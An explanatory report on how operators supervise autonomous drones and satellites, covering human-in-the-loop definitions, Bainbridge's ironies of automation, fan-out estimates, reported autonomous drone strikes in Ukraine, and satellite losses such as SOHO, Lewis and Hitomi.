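# Operator competence and human control in autonomous drone and satellite systems

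## Drones, satellites and the people who supervise them

A drone is an aircraft with no one on board. The crew who fly it sit in a control station, which may be a few miles away or on another continent. Satellite crews work in much the same way, at a greater distance. Software now does much of the steering, pointing and timing that both kinds of crew once did by hand, and the crews mostly supervise it. An operator is a person who directs or supervises a drone or satellite from a control station, alone or in a crew.

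In July 2021 a crew at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada supervised an MQ-9 Reaper, a large American drone that can carry missiles, as it landed itself at Holloman Air Force Base in New Mexico. Until then every Reaper landing had needed a specialised crew at the airfield. According to AFRC News' *MQ-9 Agile Combat Employment*, the Nellis crew used the drone's targeting pod to survey the runway and gave the landing software the data it needed to fly the traffic pattern and touch down. Under the original procedure, the drone had to be standing on the runway while a crew marked the reference points. Sanchez reported in *Untethered MQ-9 from Creech lands at Holloman* that staff at Holloman kept a backup radio link ready for emergencies but did not help with the landing.

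The crew in Nevada still had to choose the right points on the runway and know what the software would do with them. They also had to tell a good approach from a bad one by watching it, and do something useful if it went wrong. Most of this is not flying in the traditional sense, though responding to a bad approach might require them to fly the aircraft at short notice.

The crew's commands reached the Reaper by satellite. Satellites also supply the position data many drones use to navigate and the images analysts use to pick targets, so a single strike can depend on two groups of supervisors who never meet. The number of these supervisors is likely to grow. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new American command for military drone operations (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). By December, its planners had deadlines (Vincent, *Internal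 Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

### Modes, loops and levels

In semi-autonomous mode, a machine carries out tasks itself but needs a person's approval for specified steps. In autonomous mode, it chooses and carries out actions within set limits, without approval for each one. The Reaper's landing software is autonomous in this sense. In *556th TES successfully launch, land first Creech AFB ATLC test*, Rio Rosado (2021) describes how the pilot activates a pre-planned profile and monitors it.

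The pilot's side of that arrangement is supervisory control, in which a person sets goals and watches while a computer does the moment-to-moment control. A Duke University research project contrasts this with manual control, in which the operator holds a small drone's height and attitude with joysticks; under supervisory control, the operator places waypoints on a map and the drone flies between them. In *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, a review for the US Army, Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010) use the engineer Thomas Sheridan's list of the supervisor's jobs, in their usual order: plan, instruct the machine, monitor it, intervene when necessary, and learn from the result. They add that how much the supervisor needs to monitor and intervene depends on how well the machine's work was planned and instructed. For example, a crew that surveys the runway carelessly makes its own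 monitoring harder.

Writers on weapons often describe human control in terms of a loop. A person in the loop must approve each action. A person on the loop can stop an action but does not have to approve it, and a person out of the loop can do neither once the action has begun. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) uses its own categories. Once switched on, an autonomous weapon system can select and attack targets without further input from an operator, whether or not an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Software may find and rank possible targets, time the shot and guide the missile, provided the operator still chooses the target.

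Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* matches "in the loop" roughly to the semi-autonomous category and "on the loop" to autonomous weapons with a supervising operator. But a homing missile that no one can call back also counts as semi-autonomous if a person picked its target, even though its operator is out of the loop after launch. American policy does not require a person in the loop, as Horowitz (2025) pointed out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. It requires that designs allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is vaguer than meaningful human control, the standard that people have enough understanding, time and power over a weapon to make and answer for decisions to use force.

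The Department's rules also exclude unarmed platforms, such as imaging satellites and surveillance drones, even when a strike depends on their images. These definitions may change, because a 2026 White House memorandum required the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

Engineers have a finer scale, with ten levels of automation. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 4 it suggests one course of action, at level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person. At level 10 it does everything and ignores the person.

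One of these numbers would mean very little for a whole drone, because its tasks can have different levels of automation. On a single flight, landing might be at level 7 and firing a missile at level 1 or 5. Searching for targets might be at level 3, where the computer narrows the options to a few, if the crew have aided target recognition (software that marks possible targets in sensor images for a person to judge). Mary Cummings, an engineer then at Duke, gave this warning at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018). She said her students hear that a level five exists and set out to design to it, when in fact "for any one mission you're going to have several different levels of automation", and the level can change with the phase of flight. The researchers who devised the scale had already separated gathering information, analysing it, deciding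 and acting, and expected the level to differ among them.

Rules also affect the level of human control. The Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on whether to engage, which Just Security interprets as a person in the loop. The same hardware supports both arrangements, so a commander could switch between them with an order, much faster than anyone could retrain the crew for the different job.

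### What an operator has to be good at

Competence is the demonstrated ability to do a task to a standard under realistic conditions, including when the automation fails. The tasks vary widely. In *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, Cummings (2014) gives a useful way to classify them. She started from Jens Rasmussen's distinction between behaviour based on skills, rules and knowledge, then added expertise and related all four to the uncertainty of the situation. The examples in the table are illustrations for drone and satellite crews; the last column gives Cummings's view.

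| Ability | What it consists of | Example | How well it automates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill (hand control) | Trained, nearly automatic correction of the gap between the actual and the intended state | Holding a drone on its approach with a joystick | Best candidate, given reliable sensors |
| Rules (procedure) | Recognising a situation and following the steps laid down for it | Working through the checklist for a lost radio link | Possible, if the rules are well established and tested |
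| Knowledge (of the system) | Reasoning from a mental model towards a goal | Finding out why two of a satellite's sensors disagree | In part: software can organise and filter the data |
| Expertise (judgement) | Fast, sound assessment under conditions unlike earlier ones | Deciding whether a strike still makes sense after the scene has changed | People do better, with the machine's help |

Manual control is the easiest task to automate because it is a feedback loop of measuring an error, correcting it and measuring again. An autopilot does this without tiring, and without the lag of about half a second that Cummings gives for human nerves and muscles. Following procedures is the next easiest, since "if this, then that" is already close to a program. The hard part, for both people and computers, is recognising which procedure applies, because a single alarm can indicate several different faults.

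The person is left to handle the uncertain part of the work. When US Airways Flight 1549 lost both engines in 2009, the captain had to judge whether he could reach an airport or should land in the Hudson River. Meanwhile, the flight computers trimmed the aircraft and calculated the ideal gliding speed, which pilots find hard to hold by hand. In the same year, ice corrupted the air-data readings on Air France Flight 447, and the crew lost control of the aircraft, which crashed. Cummings attributes the crash to the crew's lack of the knowledge and expertise needed to cope with that kind of uncertainty. These accidents illustrate how work tends to be divided between the machine and the crew in an emergency, though two cases do not establish a general rule.

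In 2014 she put knowledge-based reasoning beyond computers "for now" and thought machine vision too weak for many tasks, but software can now do much more of the higher-level work in the table. Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, a Russian drone of 2025, as autonomous, and it can reportedly find, select and attack targets with no operator involved. Her two conditions for safe automation have held up better than her view of what computers can't do. Automating any of the four is safest where the sensors are reliable and the situation resembles the ones the designers planned for, and the operator has to handle the cases that don't meet those conditions.

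Operators who supervise automation also have to reason about when to use it and whether to use it at all, a task that doesn't exist under manual control. *SRK as a framework for the development of training*, which applies Rasmussen's scheme to systems with several levels of automation, includes this reasoning among the operator's tasks. A Reaper crew, for example, needs to know how to start the landing software and also which runways and weather should make them hesitate to use it.

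At the 2018 workshop Cummings described the four abilities as stages of learning, in which mastering the basic skills frees attention for rules, and so on up to expertise. Expertise also requires experience of things going wrong. A pilot with thousands of uneventful hours, she wrote, is less of an expert than one who met many system failures in the same time. Reliable automation makes expertise harder to develop because operators see fewer failures and miss the early stages through which they used to learn the later ones.

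### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had worked out the consequences three decades earlier in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from flight decks. She used "irony" to mean a result directly opposite to what one might expect.

1. Designers automate what they know how to specify. The operator gets the remainder, which is to watch the automation and take over when something abnormal happens.
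2. Hand skills decay without use, especially the fine control of how much and when. A practised operator moves a plant to a new setting with few actions. One who is out of practice overshoots, and then cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the correction was.
3. Knowledge needs use as well. People recall readily what they recall often, and they come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing what follows. Classroom teaching without practice leaves little behind.
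4. Good decisions need a current picture of the process, which takes time to build. Manual operators might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator whom an alarm has just called in has no such half hour.
5. Watching is a poor substitute for doing. Even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour.
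6. Takeovers come when something is already wrong. They therefore call for more skill than usual, and for an operator with less to do than usual.

The operator is therefore left with the rare, hard cases but loses the practice needed to handle them. Bainbridge called this job "very boring but very responsible". She also concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

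The premises are factual claims, and Bainbridge mostly cited evidence for them rather than testing them herself. The fifth, that such monitoring is humanly impossible, is stronger than she needed, because the conclusion follows even if people are only unreliable at it. Cummings says only that people find it very difficult to hold their attention for more than 20 to 30 minutes. The conclusion depends more on the second and third premises, which assume that operators get their practice from the job itself. An employer can change that by arranging practice for them. Bainbridge suggested a short spell of hands-on control in every shift or, if that is out of the question, time in a simulator. She noted that no one can simulate a fault that no one has thought of, so training for unforeseen faults has to teach general strategies for solving problems.

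She supported automation in some cases and wanted the machine to handle any shutdown that is simple and cheap. Where a failure unfolds within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not supply one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built. Drones pose the same problem as her example of a difficult intermediate case, an aircraft in flight, which someone or something has to keep stable while the crew work out what has happened.

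Later generations of drone and satellite operators may also lack skills that earlier ones gained through manual control. Bainbridge reported a similar concern about automated plants, which were relying on the skills of people who had once controlled them by hand. The Reaper's landing software reduces the need for hand-flown take-offs and landings, as it was partly meant to do. A pilot who has flown hundreds of them by hand is well placed to notice an approach going wrong, but experiments would be needed to show how well a pilot who has flown none would do. Skill fade, the loss of a learned ability through lack of practice, does not quite describe someone who never had the ability. Currency rules, which require operators to have practised a task recently enough to be allowed to perform it, address skill fade but do little about skills that newcomers never learn.

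Companies and armed forces install a computer because it decides faster than a person and weighs more factors. Ironically, this also means that the person supervising it cannot check its working in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. That may be adequate for a chemical plant, but it is an uncomfortable position for an operator with a few seconds to approve a target that software has proposed.

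Bainbridge also noted that it is odd to train people to follow instructions and then put them in the system to supply intelligence. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends this criticism to the whole profession that designs work around people. The profession treats variation in how people act as a liability and tries to remove it through training, procedures, design and automation, although few of these tools would work if people did not adapt. If this criticism is right, testing whether a crew follows the checklist measures only part of its competence.

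Researchers now have separate names for several of the problems Bainbridge described with monitoring and takeover. Situation awareness is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Complacency is checking a machine less often than its real reliability warrants. Automation bias is following a machine's advice, or relying on its lack of warnings, when other available evidence shows the machine is wrong. Mode confusion, which figures in accidents involving the British Army's Watchkeeper drone, is acting on a mistaken belief about what the automation is doing or will do next. Complacency and automation bias are easy to confuse. A complacent Reaper crew would not look at the runway picture during the landing. A crew showing automation bias would see the drone drifting off the centreline but trust the software because no warning had sounded.

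## How a drone and its operator divide the work

A drone crew does several jobs at once, and some depend on others. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, described the jobs as nested control loops (feedback loops like an autopilot's). The innermost loop keeps the aircraft stable, the next takes it where it needs to go, and the outermost manages the sensors and the mission. In their scheme, the decision to strike belongs to the outermost loop, but it differs enough from pointing a camera to need separate treatment.

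A failure in an inner loop disrupts the loops outside it. A drone that can't stay level can't follow its route, and if it is off its route it can't watch its target. The operator therefore has to deal with inner-loop problems first. Cummings and colleagues cite numerous crashes of the Predator, the Reaper's smaller predecessor, caused by crews getting these priorities wrong.

### The control loops

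The flight computer keeps the aircraft stable by reading gyroscopes, accelerometers and other sensors many times a second and adjusting the control surfaces or rotor speeds. The operator sees an artificial horizon with figures for speed and height. A Reaper pilot can take over with a stick, but a radio signal takes about a quarter of a second to reach a geostationary satellite and come back down. The command and the video of its effect each make that trip, so the pilot sees the result at least half a second late, before any delay from relays and video processing. This delay is one reason Reaper landings used to need a crew at the airfield. If the link fails, the flight computer still keeps the aircraft stable, because everything it needs for that is on board.

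For navigation, the computer takes a list of waypoints and the drone's position, which usually comes from satellites. It works out a heading and speed, then passes them to the inner loop. The operator sees a symbol moving across a map and can drag a waypoint, change the height or order the drone to circle. The symbol shows the computer's estimate of the drone's position, so a false satellite signal can put the symbol in the wrong place without any obvious sign of trouble.

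When the link drops, a large drone normally follows a plan that the crew loaded beforehand, such as flying to a holding point and circling there until someone regains contact. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, noted that most unmanned vehicles can carry a plan of this kind, though the mission is likely to suffer. The plan also goes out of date. A route that was clear at take-off may run through a storm three hours later, and a busy crew can easily forget to update it.

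In the mission loop, software can point the camera at given coordinates, keep a moving vehicle in the frame and mark objects that resemble targets. The operator watches the video and decides where to look, what to follow and what to do next. On a Reaper, a second crew member, the sensor operator, does much of this work. If the link fails, the drone may keep recording, but no one can watch the video or redirect the camera.

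Someone also has to check the engine, the fuel and the radio throughout the flight. Crews tend to neglect this when they are busy with something else. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016), five experienced military operators supervised five simulated drones by comparing 13 readings for each drone with a paper checklist. Checking one drone took five minutes, and tracing a fault to its source took 13 minutes on average. The researchers then changed the display to show all five drones at once and mark each reading as normal, warning or fault. The time for a check fell to two minutes, and the operators noticed most faults within about five seconds. They were no faster at finding the source of a fault, which takes knowledge of the system as well as a clear warning.

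In the strike loop, the computer calculates whether a weapon can reach the target and helps guide it there. The operator sees the target and the weapon's status, and can fire or hold back. When software proposes the attack, the operator may have to approve it, or may have only a short time to veto it. Operators of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system had about 15 seconds to veto an attack during the Iraq war, according to Cummings and colleagues.

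A Reaper fires only on a command from its crew, so if the link fails before the command, the drone does not fire. After firing a laser-guided missile, the crew can sometimes steer it away by moving the laser spot off the target, if the link holds for the few seconds the missile is in flight. A drone that carries its own targeting software can continue an attack after losing the link. Whoever sets up the mission decides beforehand whether the drone should turn back or carry on if the link is lost.

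### Three kinds of drone

The table compares large remotely piloted aircraft such as the Reaper with two kinds of smaller drone common in discussions of the war in Ukraine. It describes typical arrangements, but individual models differ.

| | Large remotely piloted aircraft | First-person-view drone with automatic final guidance | Group that searches an area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | Autopilot, with the pilot able to take over | Flight computer, following the pilot's stick | Software on board |
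| Navigation | Autopilot, along the crew's waypoints | Pilot, using live video | Software, within an area set before launch |
| Finding the target | Crew and analysts, sometimes with software | Pilot | Recognition software |
| Last human decision | Firing, or steering the missile away | Marking the target in the picture | Launching the group |
| If the link fails | Follows the stored plan and does not fire | Completes the attack if the pilot has already marked a target | Carries on |

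A first-person-view drone is small and cheap, and its pilot usually wears goggles that show the view from its camera. With automatic final guidance, the pilot marks a target in the picture and software steers the drone towards it. The software finds the marked patch in each new frame and keeps it near the centre. It doesn't need to recognise whether the patch shows a tank or a tractor, and it may lose the patch in smoke or start following something that looks similar. A drone with this guidance counts as semi-autonomous under the American definitions, as does a homing missile.

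A pilot most needs the radio link during the last part of the flight, which is also when the link is most likely to fail. Suppose the drone is 10 kilometres from its pilot and 500 metres from an enemy jammer. In open air, signal strength falls with the square of the distance. The jammer is 20 times closer than the pilot, so if both transmit at the same power, the jammer's signal is 400 times stronger at the drone. The drone is also descending, so hills and buildings begin to block its video signal. Automatic guidance covers this stretch without a radio link.

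Some drones avoid radio jamming without autonomy by trailing a thin optical fibre, through which the pilot can keep control until impact. The fibre adds weight, limits the range and can snag or break. Each drone also needs its own pilot, whereas a group that searches by itself doesn't need a link or a pilot for each aircraft.

Armies do not routinely publish how many of their drones can finish an attack alone, so the public figures are incomplete. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* reports that interceptor drones, which attack other aircraft, made nearly 30% of Ukraine's aerial kills in 2026, with success rates of up to 95% when AI assists them. These figures don't show how many attacks on soldiers or vehicles use automatic guidance.

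Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify the target in the final stage of an interception, according to UNITED24 Media. But the same article says that Ukraine has no official policy on deploying autonomous weapons that use AI, so it is unclear how far the prohibition reaches. A Ukrainian commander said that his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems and that people always make the key decisions (InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026)).

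### Attacks without a pilot

The best-known exception in Ukraine is a test near Bakhmut in 2024, which New Scientist reported on 10 June 2026 (Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time*, 2026). Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, said ten quadcopters flew to the front line and switched to a "Terminator mode", in which they attacked whatever they detected in a set area. They had no link to an operator and sent back no video. People later flew other drones over the area and found what he described as "a couple of soldiers, one truck" (Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*).

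Kokhanovskyy's statements are the only public evidence for these deaths, according to UNITED24 Media. He makes drones and has an interest in how capable people think the drones are. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the report as unconfirmed and places the test more precisely, near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. Even if he is right about the deaths, finding bodies and a truck afterwards doesn't establish what each drone recognised, how many drones missed, or whether pilots would have done better.

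A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, but its report did not make clear whether the drones had killed anyone (Newshub's *Drones that kill without human input already used in conflicts* (2021)).

There is more physical evidence for the attack in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, in which a small Russian winged drone killed three civilians near a petrol station. Katola's *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026) reports that investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer, in the wreckage, with unencrypted object-recognition software on it. Ukrainian investigators compared the wreck with those from several other attacks and concluded that Russia was letting AI choose the final target (Tu.no, *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner,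 mener Ukraina*, 2026). In The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the account of how operators directed the drone comes from Ukrainian officials, drone experts and specialists who had examined the wreckage.

These investigators work for one side in the war, but a computer and readable code are much stronger evidence than a manufacturer's recollection. The computer and code show what the drone was equipped to do, but they are weaker evidence of what the software recognised in the drone's last seconds.

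In the opinion article *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) says that operators had programmed the drone to destroy propane tanks at the station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. The three people who died were probably not its intended target. On this account, people chose the place and the type of object, and the software was meant to find the object itself. The civilians may have died because the navigation loop failed to take the drone over a building, rather than because the software made a mistake in recognising a target. A pilot watching live video might have pulled up or turned away, but the drone had no link to a pilot.

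*This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, September 2026) describes a test in which a Swedish drone chose a target and bombed it. A person had drawn a map of the permitted area in advance, and the software chose a target within that area, so the human part of the decision was unusually simple. Because this was a demonstration rather than an attack in war, it can't show how the arrangement would work with jamming, decoys or civilians nearby.

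### From the moment of attack to the plan

A Reaper crew decides to fire while looking at the target. The pilot of a first-person-view drone makes that decision when marking the target, perhaps seconds before impact. In the Bakhmut, Zaporizhzhia and Swedish cases, people made their last decision before the drone had found anything. They chose an area, a type of object or both, and the software looked for whatever fit that choice.

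When drones search an area for targets themselves, the person planning the search has to judge everything that could enter the area before they finish, including people who aren't there yet, whereas a crew watching a lorry has to judge only that lorry. A drone flying 20 kilometres at 100 kilometres an hour arrives 12 minutes after launch, long enough for someone on foot to walk a kilometre. The planner also needs to know what the software mistakes for a target, and what lies along the flight path if the drone falls short. Knowing how to fly by hand doesn't help with any of this. The planner may never see how the attack turned out.

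Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that once a drone is jammed, only the decisions made before launch can count towards legal responsibility, and that the operators at Zaporizhzhia had chosen a category of target rather than a specific victim. The second point is also true of older weapons, since a crew that lays a minefield doesn't choose its victims either. But unlike a minefield, which stays in place, a searching drone carries its weapon to whatever its software recognises, so errors in recognition matter much more.

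How much control is lost by moving the decision from the moment of attack to the planning stage depends on how well operators were making it before. Andrew Hoskins, a professor of AI, memory and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that keeping a human in the loop is an illusion, because operators are almost always under pressure to defer to the machine's speed and authority. If he is right, the move gives up less control than it seems to. His argument is strongest for an operator who has seconds to approve a target proposed by software, and much weaker for a pilot who found the target without the software's help or a crew that has watched a building for hours.

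The move isn't inevitable. Kokhanovskyy is now building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs a person only at the last step, according to Small Wars Journal. In his earlier test, the last step was the only one without a person. A person at the last step can refuse a bad target, but 64 interceptors could present many targets in a short time, which raises the question of how many drones one person can handle.

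### How many drones one person can handle

Researchers call this number fan-out, or FO. Cummings and Mitchell estimated an upper limit for it with a formula:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long a drone can operate without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to restore acceptable performance. Waiting time (WT) is how long a drone that needs help waits for the operator to start. While one drone operates unattended, the operator can attend to NT / (IT + WT) others, so the total number of drones is NT / (IT + WT) + 1.

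Suppose a drone can fly alone for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of the operator's attention. With no waiting, FO is 120/30 + 1, or 5. If each drone waits 20 seconds before the operator gets to it, FO falls to 120/50 + 1, or 3.4, which means three drones in practice. To get back to five, engineers would have to extend the time each drone can fly alone to 200 seconds or cut the interaction to 10 seconds.

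Even the first answer is optimistic, because five drones that each need 30 seconds out of every 150 take up all of the operator's time. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which performance became much worse once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. In this example, 3.5 drones would keep the operator busy 70% of the time, not counting any waiting.

A drone waits mainly because it is in a queue behind another one or because the operator has not noticed that it needs help. To measure both causes, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience, supervise four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. Each participant used one of four displays, which ranged from a plain table of times to a version that armed and fired the weapons itself unless the participant objected within 30 seconds. Each did one session with seven changes of plan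 and another with 13.

Drones waited an average of 264 seconds for the operator to notice a problem, but only 35 seconds in a queue. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. When the researchers put the waiting times into the formula, the estimated capacity fell by 36% with the display that acted unless the operator vetoed it, and by up to 67% with the others.

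The display that recommended schedule changes did badly in the harder session. Its users kept trying to perfect the schedule and stopped noticing what the drones were doing. Only three people used each display, so this is weak evidence about which display is best. The evidence that unnoticed problems cause most of the waiting is stronger, because their share of the total waiting time did not differ significantly between displays.

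Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, tested whether the formula could predict the best team size. Twelve people directed two, four, six or eight simulated robots that had to collect objects from a maze and get out within eight minutes. The number of objects collected levelled off at six robots, but people lost more robots with six or eight than with two or four, so the best size was between four and six. The formula's estimates were fairly consistent but too low when it included waiting time. When it left waiting time out, the estimate rose with the number of robots in the session that supplied the measurements.

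Neglect time depends partly on the operator. People with only two robots kept adjusting their routes, so the robots appeared to need frequent attention. With eight, the same people left them alone for longer. An engineer who measures neglect time with two drones and puts it into the formula may therefore get the wrong answer for six.

Other studies' estimates of how many vehicles one operator can handle vary with the job. In the studies that Cummings and colleagues reviewed, operators handled four or five vehicles when they had to approve the computer's proposals and had some help with navigation. Estimates reached eight to 12 only with more automation. The estimate of 12 was for Tomahawk missiles that needed almost no steering. The estimate of eight was for search munitions whose software was assumed to find targets and choose which munition would attack. No operational system could do this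 in 2007. Porat and colleagues found that an experienced operator could supervise the health of up to 15 drones but manage the missions and sensors of only three. Teams usually did better than one person with the same number of drones, except when the tasks were similar or the areas overlapped.

Researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center and the Florida Institute of Technology reached a similar range by asking operators. They flew five drones at once, with one supervisor per aircraft, and then simulated one person watching several. Operators who were shown still mock-ups of a ten-aircraft display worried about the amount of information. The researchers concluded that going from four aircraft to ten "would fundamentally change the task" and would probably need a new interface, Aerospace America reported.

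Virginia Stouffer, a consultant who heard the presentation, made the stronger claim that more than four aircraft would be problematic. Her claim fits the worked example's result of 3.4, but the agreement means little because the example's times are invented and the NASA finding is based on operators' opinions rather than a measured drop in performance. Michael Politowicz, one of the NASA researchers, said the limit depends on what the operator has to do.

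The formula also uses averages, but an operator who can manage five drones that need help in turn may not manage two that lose their engines in the same minute. It counts every drone the same, although one may be landing while another is about to fire. It has no term for boredom or overload, and it assumes that one person controls independent drones, rather than a crew sharing the work. Cummings and Mitchell could not isolate the time operators need to understand the situation each time they switch drones. *Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Wickens, Gosakan and colleagues, 2013) models how each added vehicle brings a smaller gain until total output starts to fall.

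For armed drones, the biggest problem with the formula is that it treats a shorter interaction as an improvement. Crandall and Cummings pointed out that this isn't always true. Cutting an interaction from 30 seconds to 10 brings the number of drones back up from 3.4 to five, but if the operator spends those 30 seconds deciding whether the people beside a vehicle are civilians, the cut may remove most of the judgement that the operator was there to provide.

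## How small crews run satellites and how satellite images become targets

Engineers have to build a satellite to run unattended for much longer than a drone, because its crew may be unable to reach it for most of the day. A satellite at a height of 550 kilometres circles the Earth about every 95 minutes, and a ground station on its path can communicate with it for about ten minutes before it drops below the horizon. Because satellites can run unattended between these contacts, a few people can look after dozens of them. Some of these satellites take the pictures that analysts use to choose targets.

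### Short contacts and long gaps

During a contact, the satellite sends down telemetry, which is readings such as battery charge, temperature and the direction it is pointing. Software on the ground compares each reading with its limits and marks any that fall outside them. The crew look at these, and at readings drifting towards a limit, while the station sends up the next batch of commands. Each command carries a time. For example, the satellite might be told to turn towards a port at 10:42, photograph it at 10:44 and send the picture down at 11:15. It carries out the list after the crew have lost contact with it. Crews of geostationary satellites, which stay above one spot, have continuous contact, as do crews whose satellites relay messages to each other, but they too mostly send plans rather than steer.

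If something fails between contacts, software on the satellite has to respond. It may handle a small fault by switching to a spare part. For a serious fault, it puts the satellite into safe mode. The satellite then turns its solar panels to the Sun, switches off whatever isn't essential and waits for the crew. Safe mode gives the crew time to think, but it works only if the satellite can still find the Sun and someone checks on it before the battery runs down.

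An automated satellite carries out tasks that people set in advance, whereas an autonomous one can change the plan on board. A satellite that photographs the port at 10:44 because of a timed command is automated, and it will take the picture even if cloud covers the port. If its software detects the cloud and photographs an airfield instead, it is autonomous. Safe mode is closer to automation because engineers choose the response beforehand. The crew can find out what an automated satellite did by reading the command list, but with an autonomous one they also have to work out why the plan changed, often from telemetry that arrives an hour later.

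The US Space Force is moving from sending satellites single commands to sending them whole plans. Its new control software, R2C2, lets an operator try out several sequences of manoeuvres, choose one and upload it with a button, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Is Testing AI to Automate Ops—and Eyeing More*. This is semi-autonomous, because a person approves the plan. Kelly Hammett, who runs the office developing R2C2, wants satellites to have more autonomy when they are under attack. He said threats would be too fast and too numerous to keep people in the loop, so satellites would have to respond on their own.

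### What three crews didn't know

Three official investigations describe crews who lost control of a satellite while its automatic fault response was running.

The Solar and Heliospheric Observatory (SOHO) is a European and American satellite that watches the Sun from about 1.5 million kilometres away. In June 1998 its crew were using a modified command sequence to calibrate its gyroscopes, which measure rotation. The sequence switched off Gyro A to reduce wear but lacked the command to restart it in an emergency. Another mistake left Gyro B 20 times too sensitive, and its exaggerated readings triggered the emergency mode. The crew corrected Gyro B without noticing that Gyro A was still off. The control computer then used Gyro A's meaningless output and fired the thrusters to correct a nonexistent roll, which made the satellite start rolling.

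Only Gyro B now showed the roll correctly. The crew saw that the two gyros disagreed, concluded that Gyro B was faulty and switched it off. They lost contact with SOHO soon afterwards. The joint investigation board of NASA and the European Space Agency found nothing wrong with the satellite itself. The crew could have prevented the loss of control by checking, at any time in more than five hours, whether Gyro A was spinning. They also had more time than they used, because engineers had designed the emergency mode to keep SOHO safe for at least 48 hours without help. Engineers regained contact with the satellite some weeks later and returned it to operation.

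NASA's Lewis satellite went into safe mode within days of its launch in August 1997. Its only operations crew saw it hold steady for about four hours, then went off duty for about nine, leaving no one to monitor it. The satellite's gyroscope measured rotation about only two axes, and the satellite was slowly spinning about the third. During the night, this motion turned its solar panels edge-on to the Sun. When the crew returned, the batteries were badly drained. They lost contact with the satellite that day and never regained it. The failure board blamed both the lack of monitoring and the design of the safe mode, which engineers had adapted from a satellite with a different distribution of mass.

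The Japanese space agency, JAXA, lost its X-ray telescope Hitomi in March 2016, five weeks after launch. After a planned turn, the control computer calculated that Hitomi was rotating at about 20 degrees an hour when it was still. The computer used the satellite's spinning wheels to counter this rotation, which set Hitomi turning. When the wheels neared their limit, the fault software switched to thrusters, using settings that the crew had uploaded four weeks before. JAXA's investigation found that the settings were wrong and that no one had properly tested them. The thrusters spun Hitomi faster until parts of it broke off. The trouble began between contacts with the ground, and the operators had not noticed their mistake because the satellite had not used the thruster settings before.

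The SOHO crew needed to know which gyroscope the computer was using and whether it was on. The Lewis crew needed to know that "steady" meant steady about two axes. Hitomi's operators needed to test the emergency response before relying on it. Skill at steering would not have helped much in any of these cases. All three investigations are at least ten years old and cover scientific satellites, so they can't show how often crews make such mistakes today.

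The SOHO and Lewis cases also bear on a proposal to remove people from more of this work. In Defense One's *As space becomes more crowded, Space Force turns to AI*, Pat Biltgen of the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton argued that as automated agents improve, distracted people monitoring them could make a system less safe. His nightmare is a tired, junior operator, alone on Christmas Eve, with too much data and the authority to switch off a vast network. SOHO partly supports him, since a person switched off the instrument that was working correctly. But Lewis needed someone to notice that the automatic response was failing. Better staffing could also solve the problem Biltgen describes, by adding a second operator and requiring both to agree.

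### Fewer people for more satellites

The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, has instead used automation to shrink its crews. T.J. Lincoln, one of its operations officials, told the conference covered by Air & Space Forces Magazine that the office had gone from "let's say, 17 folks on a crew to three operating an entire ...". He did not say how many satellites the three look after or who helps them when several have problems at once.

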